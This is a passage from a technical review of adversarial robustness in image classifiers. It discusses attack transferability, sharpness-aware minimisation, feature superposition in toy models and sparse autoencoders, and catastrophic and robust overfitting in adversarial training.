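| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2% | 96% |

The conversion is rough because the failures include images that the network misclassified without an attack. For the ordinary network, these were 5.9% of the test images, and excluding them lowers the 17% at 1/255 to about 14%. The adversarially trained network's 61.6% at 8/255 is also higher than in most comparable experiments, probably because an attack that must produce one particular wrong class is weaker than one that can produce any wrong class.

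Against the ordinary network, about half the successful attacks at 1/255 exploited flaws specific to that network, but almost none did at 8/255. Such flaws still existed at the larger budget, since Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations fooled an ordinary network there. Crawford and colleagues suggest that PGD, which follows the gradient, favours features at larger budgets because predictive features shape the loss most during training. The table therefore counts only the weaknesses that PGD exploited, not all the weaknesses a network has.

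### What SAM removes

At 1/255, SAM raised robust accuracy by 12.6 points. The share of all test images on which low-scoring attacks succeeded fell from 17% to 2%, while the share for higher-scoring attacks rose by about three percentage points. By this count, the whole gain came from removing flaws of individual networks. A cutoff of 0.10 gives the same result. With a cutoff of 0.01, low-scoring attacks account for only about 60% of the gain, so the conclusion depends somewhat on the cutoff.

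The pattern is similar for a ResNet-18 on SVHN. At 3/255, SAM raised robust accuracy from 47.7% to 64.0%, and the share of test images misclassified under attacks scoring below 0.05 fell from about 12% to zero.

Removing these flaws helps only at small perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 3/255, SAM cut the share of images misclassified under low-scoring attacks from 31% to 7%, but robust accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%, because PGD could still succeed by changing features.

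Crawford and colleagues also measured how large a perturbation must be to change features. They used an attack that looks for the shortest successful perturbation, but took its gradients from the four comparison networks, so it moved the image in directions that affect all of them. The average ℓ∞ size needed to fool the attacked network was 0.013 after ordinary training, 0.013 after SAM and 0.051 after adversarial training, or about 3, 3 and 13 levels out of 255. On SVHN the figures were 0.021, 0.019 and 0.045.

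SAM therefore doesn't seem to make features harder to change. This is evidence against Zhang and colleagues' view that SAM favours robust features, which they had not tested directly in deep networks.

The fourfold increase after adversarial training is less informative about the mechanism. Adversarial training widens margins, and no perturbation shorter than the margin can fool the network. The figure therefore had to rise whether or not the network stopped using fragile features.

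Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, attacked ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 and tested the perturbed images on ten networks trained ordinarily, without SAM. Images made by attacking an ordinary network fooled these networks 56.1% of the time on average, compared with 85.5% for images made by attacking a network trained with SAM at the strength Crawford and colleagues used. So the high scores of attacks on SAM networks aren't due only to SAM making its networks resemble one another.

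Gubri and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that transfer depends only on features. During ordinary training, transfer peaked just after each cut in the learning rate, when the loss became flatter in the weights, and then declined. The pattern was much the same for networks trained on the robust and non-robust data sets of Ilyas and colleagues. If transfer fell because networks were replacing robust features with fragile ones, the pattern should have differed between the two data sets. Flatness may make attacks transfer better without changing which features a network uses, and this may account for some of SAM's effect on the scores.

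Crawford and colleagues link low scores to sharpness more directly by plotting the loss around attacked images. They moved the images in random directions and tracked the loss for the attacker's class. In their examples, low-scoring attacks lay in narrow dips, where a small further change raised that loss steeply. The loss around high-scoring attacks was about as smooth as it was around unaltered test images. These plots show smoothness with respect to the input, but SAM flattens the loss with respect to the weights. The experiments suggest that flatness in the weights reduces these narrow dips, but they don't show how.

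### Flaws that remain after adversarial training

At 8/255, low-scoring attacks made up 26.1% of successes against the adversarially trained network and only 0.1% against the ordinary one. PGD could fool the ordinary network on nearly every image by changing features, so it seldom succeeded any other way. It succeeded much less often against the adversarially trained network, so attacks that used the remaining flaws made up a larger share of a smaller total. The larger share therefore doesn't mean that adversarial training created new flaws.

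The total failure rate is therefore the better guide. At 5/255, the adversarially trained network misclassified 21% of test images, and it already got about 12% wrong without an attack. PGD found few weaknesses of either kind. On SVHN, only 3.9% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.05. Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training both makes features more robust and protects against individual flaws. This agrees with Nakkiran's examples, which implied that feature suppression is at most part of the explanation.

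### Fragile features in "robust" data

Flaws of individual networks might also explain why ordinary training on distilled images gives so little robustness. Crawford and colleagues distilled CIFAR-10 images from an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network's accuracy was 84.5% on unaltered images and 42.2% under attack at 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training.

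If individual flaws caused that difference, most successful attacks should have low scores, but at 8/255 only 6.4% scored below 0.05. Crawford and colleagues infer that the network had learned fragile features again, despite training on supposedly robust data.

They also distilled a second data set from this new network. Its images still looked like their starting images, as images distilled from an ordinary network do. Images distilled from the adversarially trained network had come to look like the class in their labels. The new network therefore seems to respond to patterns that people cannot recognise.

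Crawford and colleagues prefer the entanglement explanation that Springer and colleagues proposed, in which robust features contain fragile parts that are predictive by themselves. Ordinary training can then produce a network that uses the fragile parts without the whole feature. If this is correct, distillation could preserve every robust feature perfectly and still fail to make the next network robust, because the training method also determines which features a network uses.

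This favours incomplete cleaning over a mere lack of protection against flaws, but mostly at the larger budget. At 3/255, 27.8% of successes scored below 0.05, which is about 16% of all test images. The gap in robust accuracy between this network and the adversarially trained one was 41 points, so individual flaws could explain up to about two fifths of it. At 8/255, the low share of successes below 0.05 shows that fragile features are enough to make the network fail, but not that the network would be robust without them, because PGD may have succeeded without having to exploit flaws.

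### What transfer can and cannot identify

The sorting assumes that an attack transfers if it changes a feature of the data, and doesn't otherwise. An experiment by Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) casts doubt on the second half of this assumption. They trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from the same initial weights, then perturbed each image so that one network would predict one random class and the other network a different one. This worked on over 90% of images. They then trained new ResNet-18s on the perturbed images. With the first network's classes as training labels, a new network classified 50.1% of real test images correctly, and with the second's, 59.2%. So the images contained useful patterns for both classes, and two almost identical networks responded to different ones. A pattern that predicts labels could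 therefore fool one network and have little effect on another. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), two accurate models trained on the same data also had different adversarial examples, because they had learned different features.

Four comparison networks can miss a pattern that only some networks use. If a perturbation would fool a quarter of all networks trained in a given way, there is a 32% chance that it fools none of the four. With ten networks, as in Nakkiran's experiment, the chance is 6%. The strict cutoff makes this less of a problem, because even a modest drop in the comparison networks' confidence raises the score above 0.05.

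All five networks also share an architecture and a training method, so a weakness common to that combination would look like a feature of the data. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that attacks transfer much better among ResNets than between ResNets and other architectures, and Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between supervised and self-supervised networks. Also testing the attacks on other architectures would help identify such weaknesses, but it would misclassify as weaknesses any real features that those architectures don't use.

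Scores are hard to compare between training methods for a similar reason. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) distilled images from one network and tested whether other networks classified them the same way. Agreement rose with the budget used in adversarial training, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which suggests that robust networks rely on more similar features. An attack on a robust network may therefore transfer more easily, and so score higher, than an equally feature-based attack on an ordinary network. Dividing by the distance between real images corrects for differences in confidence but not for differences in how easily attacks transfer.

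Crawford and colleagues say that the two kinds of attack probably lie on a continuous spectrum, and that even perturbations built to avoid features may contain traces of them. The shares in the table are therefore best read as comparisons at a fixed cutoff rather than counts of two separate populations. This uncertainty affects the exact percentages more than it affects the large drop with SAM at 1/255.

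Even if an attack transferred perfectly between many kinds of network, that would not prove that it exploits a fragile pattern in the data. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that separately trained networks can develop similar overlaps between their features, and that attacks exploiting those overlaps transfer. Such an attack would score high on Crawford and colleagues' measure, even though it exploits how the networks store their features.

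## Feature interference in small models

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a network trained on photographs, so researchers can't directly measure how much those features overlap. To test whether overlap makes networks fragile, they have mostly used small models trained on synthetic data, where the inputs are the features and every overlap can be computed from the weights.

### How small overlaps add up

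Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced the model that most of this work uses. It compresses a list of feature values $x$ into fewer hidden dimensions, then tries to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction for one feature, and the entries of $W^\top W$ are the inner products between these directions. Training minimises the squared difference between $x'$ and $x$.

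Suppose a model represents three features in two dimensions, using directions of length 1 that lie 120 degrees apart. Each pair of directions then has an inner product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the values before the ReLU are (1, −0.5, −0.5). The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the model recovers the input exactly. If the first two features are both active with a value of 1, the values before the ReLU are (0.5, 0.5, −1), and the model recovers only half of each. Storing a third feature is therefore worthwhile only if the features are rarely active together.

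Larger models also have positive overlaps. With 100 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.2. One fully active feature then shifts another feature's output by about 0.2, which a bias $b$ of −0.2 can cancel. But an attack of ℓ2 length $r$ can change all 100 inputs at once, each in the direction that raises the chosen output. Before the bias, the best attack raises it by

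$$r\sqrt{1^2 + 99\times 0.2^2} \approx 2.2\,r.$$

If the features didn't overlap, the rise would be at most $r$. Only a fifth of the 2.2$r$ rise comes from changing the feature's own input. The rest comes from changing each of the other 99 inputs by about 0.09$r$.

### Sparsity, superposition and vulnerability

Elhage and colleagues controlled superposition by varying sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero. When they trained a model with five features and two dimensions on dense data, it represented only the two most important features, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

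Elhage and colleagues then attacked larger models with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Even models this simple showed gradient masking. On very sparse inputs, the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time, which made gradient attacks work poorly, so they calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights. They also point out that superposition can remain the best solution even with unlimited data, so more data need not remove the vulnerability. They hesitated to say how much of this applies to real networks.

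Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models, varying the share of features active at a time from 100% down to 10%. Under the calculated attack, vulnerability and features per dimension correlated at about 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the weights that define features per dimension also determine how far the attack can move the output. Their main results used a one-step gradient attack, with a little random noise added first to avoid gradient masking. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs.

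Changing the sparsity changes the inputs as well as the overlaps. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should weaken their result, because an attack has fewer ReLUs to act through when fewer features are active. The attack also gets shorter in absolute terms, from about 0.6 to 0.2, because its length depends on the average input, so I think the trend is real for these models.

### Superposition after adversarial training

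Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training and found that it reduced superposition, but they needed attacks 80% as long as the input to eliminate it. Gorton and Lewis used attacks 10% as long as the input and trained on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, this training reduced both the number of features per dimension and the models' vulnerability to attack. In the pair of models they plotted in detail, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

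The paper describes this result as robustness controlling superposition. But adversarial training changes the weights, which determine both robustness and superposition, so the fall in superposition could be a side effect of training rather than a result of greater robustness. The measure of superposition also depends on the squared weights, so shrinking every weight by 10% lowers it by 19%, even though the model loses no features.

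The robust models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so something other than the number of features per dimension must have helped. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are harder to exploit than others, but they found that robust and ordinary models arranged their features in very similar ways. Smaller weights or more negative biases might explain some of the extra robustness.

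### Dropping features that are smaller than the attack

Elimadi tested whether adversarial training lowers superposition by making a model drop its non-robust features. The test used the same 100 features and 20 dimensions, but Elimadi labelled 30 features robust and multiplied their values by 6, then labelled the other 70 non-robust and multiplied theirs by 0.2. A feature counted as dropped if its column in $W$ was shorter than 0.01. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels tested, from 0.78 to 0.90. The ordinary model dropped no features at the two highest levels.

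The set-up nearly guarantees this outcome, because almost any way of lowering the loss under attack would involve giving up the small features. The attacker's budget is a tenth of the average input length, which depends almost entirely on the large features. At a sparsity of 0.9, about three large features are active at a time, with values between 5.4 and 6, so the average length is about 9.4 and the budget about 0.9. About seven small features are active at a time, none above 0.2, and their combined length is about 0.5. The attacker can therefore erase them all, or give an absent one a value more than four times its natural maximum. Recovering a small feature lowers the squared error by at most 0.04, while reproducing a false value of 0.9 adds about 0.8.

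The cutoff of 0.01 also makes the contrast with the ordinary model hard to interpret. A column of length 0.02 counts as kept, even though it passes only 0.04% of its feature's value to the output.

A second experiment, in which all 100 features had the same size, is more informative. Active features had values of at least 0.78, and by my calculation the budget was only 0.3 to 0.4, too small to erase an active feature. The adversarially trained model still dropped more features than the ordinary one at all four sparsity levels tested. Adversarial training can therefore reduce superposition even when no feature is inherently more fragile than the others. However, Elimadi chose these levels because the effect appears there. At sparsity levels of 0.98 and above, both models kept every feature.

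Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more than the kept ones, but the formula given for interference doesn't measure overlap between features. It uses $WW^\top$, a 20 × 20 matrix that compares hidden units, while the overlaps between features are in $W^\top W$, which is 100 × 100. For the three directions 120 degrees apart, every off-diagonal entry of $WW^\top$ is zero, even though every pair of features overlaps.

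A matrix with 20 rows can't give separate values for 100 features, so the code may have used the correct matrix. Even then, the comparison would be doubtful, because Elimadi normalised $W$ first. If that gave every column a length of 1, the interference reported for a dropped feature describes a direction that the model hardly uses. Elimadi also takes a total overlap near −1 as a sign of opposite pairs, but three directions 120 degrees apart also have a total of −1 each, because each has an overlap of −0.5 with each of the other two.

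### A classifier with room for every class

These models reconstruct their inputs, so they cannot misclassify anything. Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear classifiers instead. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the class with the most total evidence is correct. The network must pass its input through a layer with $m$ dimensions before it computes scores for $k$ classes. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

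For an attack from class $s$ to class $t$, the ℓ2 perturbation that most raises the score of $t$ relative to $s$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top(w_t - w_s),$$

where $W_e$ maps the inputs to the narrow layer and $w_c$ is the direction that determines the score of class $c$. In the trained models, the inputs for each class had nearly the same direction as its score. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for a third class $c$ in proportion to $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$. PGD found almost the same perturbations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the formula.

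When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attacks failed. This is partly because the correct answer in this task depends only on sums of inputs, so a linear network with enough dimensions can compute it exactly, leaving no mistakes for an attacker to find. A wider network would still make mistakes on photographs.

The width of the narrow layer strongly affects robust accuracy. At a budget of 0.2, robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. The five-dimensional task has more classes, so the number of classes can't explain the lower accuracy in two dimensions.

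The formula also shows that some overlap is harmless. An attack can use a third class only if that class's direction overlaps those of $s$ and $t$ unequally. If three classes have directions 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, each class's score equals 1.5 times its evidence minus half the total evidence. The scores then always rank the classes correctly, and no attack can succeed. The number of features per dimension therefore cannot determine vulnerability alone, which supports Gorton and Lewis's conjecture about arrangements.

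The arrangement of features also affected how often attacks transferred between models. When the inputs were uncorrelated, separately trained models arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the arrangements were nearly the same, and 98% transferred.

### Interference in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also put a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to controlling superposition in a realistic network. Average overlap is the mean absolute cosine similarity between pairs of class directions. Corrupted images have defects such as blur and noise. The attack is PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

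| Dimensions for 10 classes | Average overlap | Correlation between attack and overlaps | Unaltered images | Corrupted images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The correlation is between each successful attack's effect on the scores of the other eight classes and the effect that the overlaps predict. The high value for two dimensions is weaker evidence than it seems. Every score depends on the position in the narrow layer, and an attack has to move that position at least partly from the source class towards the target. With only two dimensions, it can hardly move the position in any other direction. The correlation shows that the overlaps shape an attack's side effects, but not that they make the attack possible.

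Accuracy under attack is more relevant to that question, and it rose by only 2.3 percentage points when the average overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12. As a share of accuracy on unaltered images, it fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use these results to argue that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity, since accuracy on corrupted images rose with the number of dimensions while accuracy under attack stayed low. But the results also suggest that overlap between class directions is not the main weakness of these networks. An average of 0.12 is close to 1/9, the value for ten directions spread as far apart as possible. In that arrangement, all the overlaps are equal and therefore harmless.

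This experiment did not control overlaps in earlier layers, which might still matter. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary.

### Estimating superposition with sparse autoencoders

The features in earlier layers have no known directions, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small additional network trained on the activations of one layer. It converts an activation vector $h$ into a longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs the vector from learned directions $d_i$:

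$$h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Training reduces the reconstruction error, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active entries small. Ideally, each learned direction matches one feature of the original network.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18s that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Each autoencoder was limited to 8, 16 or 32 active entries. At every limit, the more robust networks had lower reconstruction error. They interpret this as evidence of less superposition, because a layer that stores more features will usually have more of them active at once, and a limited autoencoder must leave more of those features out.

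This is indirect evidence, since reconstruction error measures neither the number of features nor their overlap. Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. One possible cause is duplication. Carletti and colleagues found more near-duplicate feature maps in adversarially trained networks, and duplicates make activations easier to compress even if distinct features overlap as much as before. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that confounds of this measure remain untested.

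Gorton and Lewis also counted active autoencoder entries. In the last stage of a ResNet18, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The PGD result is consistent with the attack exploiting many features at once, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might need more entries to reconstruct any unusual activation.

Another measure based on autoencoders gives a different result. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate each entry's share $p_i$ of the total activity and define the effective number of features as

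$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right).$$

$F$ is 10 when ten entries are equally active and close to 1 when a single entry dominates. Adversarial training tended to lower $F$ on difficult tasks or in narrow networks, and to raise it on easy tasks or in wide ones. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $F$ fell by up to half in early layers but rose as much as fourfold in deep ones. This increase would be hard to explain if adversarial training worked mainly by reducing the number of features in superposition.

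This result doesn't rule out less interference, because $F$ measures how evenly activity is spread, not how much directions overlap. The ResNet-18s that Bereska and colleagues measured may also have been poor classifiers. They were trained with perturbation budgets from 0.1 to 0.3. If these are ℓ∞ budgets on pixel values from 0 to 1, even the smallest is about three times the usual 8/255, and Ding and colleagues found that standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 learned almost nothing at 24/255, or 0.094.

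### The missing experiment in full-size networks

A better test would reduce overlap throughout a full-size network, without training on attacked images or reducing the network's capacity, and then measure robustness with AutoAttack. Gorton and Lewis say they have no method for controlling superposition in real networks, and Bereska and colleagues list such interventions as future work. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues still considered it an open question whether reducing overlap at a fixed capacity would improve robustness.

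Some researchers have imposed a related property, in which each neuron responds to a single concept. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, trained ResNet-18s this way on 100 ImageNet classes. When 90% of the labels used to train the final classifier were wrong, its accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 34.4% for a classifier trained on ordinary features. The networks were also more robust to random noise in the images, but these experiments did not include adversarial attacks. Giving each neuron one concept also does not necessarily reduce superposition. Perpendicular feature directions do not overlap, but if they are not aligned with the neurons, each neuron responds to several concepts. Rotating the directions into alignment would give each neuron a single concept without changing any overlap.

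## What failures of adversarial training reveal

Adversarial training sometimes stops working partway through. The network keeps getting better at classifying attacked training images but becomes less robust to attacks on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, which affects training with attacks of very few steps, nearly all the robustness disappears within an epoch or so. In robust overfitting, it declines over many epochs, even when the training attack is strong. Both failures let researchers compare a network with a slightly earlier version of itself, which avoids many of the differences found between separately trained networks.

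### Collapse under one-step training

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single PGD step from the original image, using the full budget. An epoch of FGSM training takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs. Researchers had long dismissed the attack as too weak to produce robustness against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that FGSM training can produce this robustness if the attack starts from a random point within the budget. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with fifty steps of PGD from ten starting points.

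| Training attack | Unaltered images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

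The networks that ended with no robustness had been reasonably robust earlier in training, then lost it within a couple of epochs. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. One-step training that avoids it produces real robustness. On small MNIST networks, exact verification proved that 96.8% of test images withstand every change of up to 0.1 after one-step training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

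Wong and colleagues thought the collapse came from a lack of variety in the perturbations. Without a random start, FGSM changes a pixel value by the whole budget or not at all, so a network might learn to resist only those extreme changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by running ten steps of PGD and then enlarging every pixel change to the whole budget. Training on these perturbations gave 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the collapse.

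They argue that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. With a step of 10/255, the typical change in a pixel value is about 7 levels instead of 8. A step of 7/255 without a random start worked about as well, reaching 45.35% robust accuracy against 45.60% with one, both with early stopping. A step of 16/255 pushes every value to the limit wherever it starts, which would explain why it failed in the table. Shorter perturbations only postpone the problem, though. With the recommended step size, the random-start method still collapsed once the budget reached 10/255. In one exception, on ImageNet at 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs, while training without one didn't.

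### The loss of local linearity

FGSM works almost as well as PGD when the gradient hardly changes within the budget, as the curvature experiments showed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\right)\right],$$

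where each entry of η is uniform between −ε and ε. In a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM at 8/255, the collapse came around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus this cosine. Unlike CURE's curvature penalty, it doesn't depend on the length of the gradients, so a network can't lower it by shrinking them. FGSM training with GradAlign didn't collapse on CIFAR-10 at any tested budget up to 32/255, or in a run of 200 epochs, though it took about three times as long as FGSM training alone.

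This doesn't settle whether non-linearity causes the collapse. The network must become less linear during the collapse, since FGSM would otherwise be as strong as PGD. GradAlign shows that local linearity is enough to keep the training attack strong, but it doesn't explain why a network trained without the penalty becomes non-linear.

The timing of the collapse gives some further evidence. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined it every few dozen batches instead of once per epoch. The training attack's direction first diverged from PGD's, with the cosine between them falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and robust accuracy dropped only afterward.

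The change doesn't require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies small random noise, and its weights grew much larger than those of the other three. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

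### A shortcut through easy features

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the cause in the data. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own simple pattern $v(y)$, made of slow waves with pixel values of ±1, and added it to every image of that class:

$$\tilde x = x + \beta\, v(y).$$

An ordinary network quickly learns the patterns and ignores the photographs. Whether an adversarially trained network can do the same depends on β. If β is much smaller than the budget, the attacker can erase the pattern, so the network relies on the photograph. If β is much larger, the pattern is enough for robust classification. If β is close to the budget, the pattern predicts the label very well but isn't robust enough to rely on alone, partly because photographs contain slow waves of their own that interfere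 with it.

Only this middle case caused a collapse. At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training was stable on the original images, but the network lost all its robustness when β was close to the budget. The same happened on several other data sets, with a larger architecture and with ℓ2 attacks. In a run with β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, the network used both the pattern and the photograph until about epoch 8. After the collapse it relied on the pattern alone, as an ordinary network does, while a PGD-trained network kept using both.

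Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that the collapse is a shortcut that lets a network avoid learning complex robust features. Their experiment is stronger evidence about causes than the alignment curves because they induced the collapse by changing the data. It shows that planting an easy feature can trigger the collapse, but not that such features cause it in unmodified data.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that the easy feature can come from the attack. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. A network that detects this information can classify attacked training images correctly without resisting the attack, much as a backdoored network responds to a planted mark.

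To test this, they added a term to the loss that encourages each perturbation to differ from the average perturbation for its class. They used a perturbation budget of 16/255, at which random-start FGSM training normally collapses. Without the term, the final network's accuracy was 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under ten-step PGD. With it, accuracy was 44.15% and 33.99%, but only 14.76% under AutoAttack. The result is consistent with their account but doesn't rule out others, since GradAlign also prevents the collapse without reference to classes. Zhao and colleagues also found that perturbations for different classes became harder to tell apart after the collapse, so any pattern that reveals the label must be faint compared with the rest of the perturbation.

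Pan's measurements help explain why training doesn't repair the damage. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout. When Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. The loss under a one-step attack can therefore stay nearly flat as the weights change, even while robustness to PGD falls steeply.

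Pan argues that the weights drift away because the training loss barely changes in that direction. This is a better explanation of why the weights don't return than of why they leave. Pan concedes that under plain FGSM training the weights drift in a consistent direction, not at random. An easy feature could be what pulls them in that direction.

### Robustness that fades during training

Stronger attacks prevent the sudden collapse but not a slower decline. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the standard PGD recipe on CIFAR-10 and tracked robust accuracy on test images. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They called this decline robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried.

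| Data set | Budget (ℓ∞) | Best robust test accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the curves, but robust accuracy still declined and its peak was lower. Wider networks were more robust, but their robustness declined too. Several standard remedies for overfitting, including weight penalties, hiding part of each image and blending pairs of images, did no better than stopping early. The exception was adding unlabelled images with labels guessed by another network. Together with early stopping, this raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from about 53% to 59.8%.

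The decline is a serious problem for the simplest version of the margin explanation. As robust training accuracy rises, more training images but fewer test images appear to have margins wider than the budget when tested with PGD. Wider training margins therefore don't reliably carry over to new images. This is better evidence than the correlation between training margins and the robustness gap, because Rice and colleagues followed the test accuracy of a single network.

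Robust overfitting also seems to be separate from the one-step collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM training with GradAlign still lost a little robustness on test images if it ran for more than 30 epochs. Researchers agree less about what causes robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists explanations based on the amount of data, the expressive power of networks and the dynamics of training.

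### Memorising the attacked images

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, start from a classifier that is accurate on ordinary images but not robust, and change it only near the training images:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is within } \epsilon \text{ of a training image } x_i,\\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

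This classifier is perfectly robust on the training images and accurate on new ones, but new images are as easy to attack as they are with the clean classifier. If images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, the definition never assigns two labels to one point. Li and Li prove that, for $N$ training images with $D$ pixel values each, a ReLU network can approximate this classifier with about $ND$ more parameters than the clean one, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the worst case, a classifier that is also robust on new images needs a number of parameters exponential in $D$.

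For CIFAR-10, $ND$ is about 154 million. Li and Li's WideResNet-34-10 has around 46 million weights and reached 99.57% robust accuracy on its training images, so real networks can memorise with fewer weights than this construction uses.

They also prove that gradient descent can find such a solution. In their data, one patch of each input contains a signal, $+\alpha$ or $-\alpha$ times a fixed direction depending on the class, and the other patches contain random noise. The attacker can change only the signal and can remove almost all of it. A network with one hidden layer first learns enough of the signal to classify unaltered inputs. Then the signal nearly stops growing in the weights, because the attack leaves so little of it in the inputs, and the network lowers the remaining loss by memorising the noise in each training input. It ends up accurate on unaltered test inputs and robust on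 the training set, but its robust error on new inputs is at least about 50%.

Their simulation ended with 100% robust accuracy on 20 training inputs and 17.5% on test inputs. But α and the budget were both 10, so the attacker could erase the signal completely and make the two classes indistinguishable. No classifier could then exceed 50% robust accuracy. The theorem uses a slightly smaller budget, so a robust solution is still possible. But it describes the network at the end of training and doesn't explain why robustness on test images first rises and then falls.

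Memorisation isn't always harmful. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can fit its attacked training data almost perfectly and still have a small robust test error, provided the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbation. To explain robust overfitting, we therefore need to know what a network learns while memorising that makes it less robust on new images.

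### Fragile features with the wrong label

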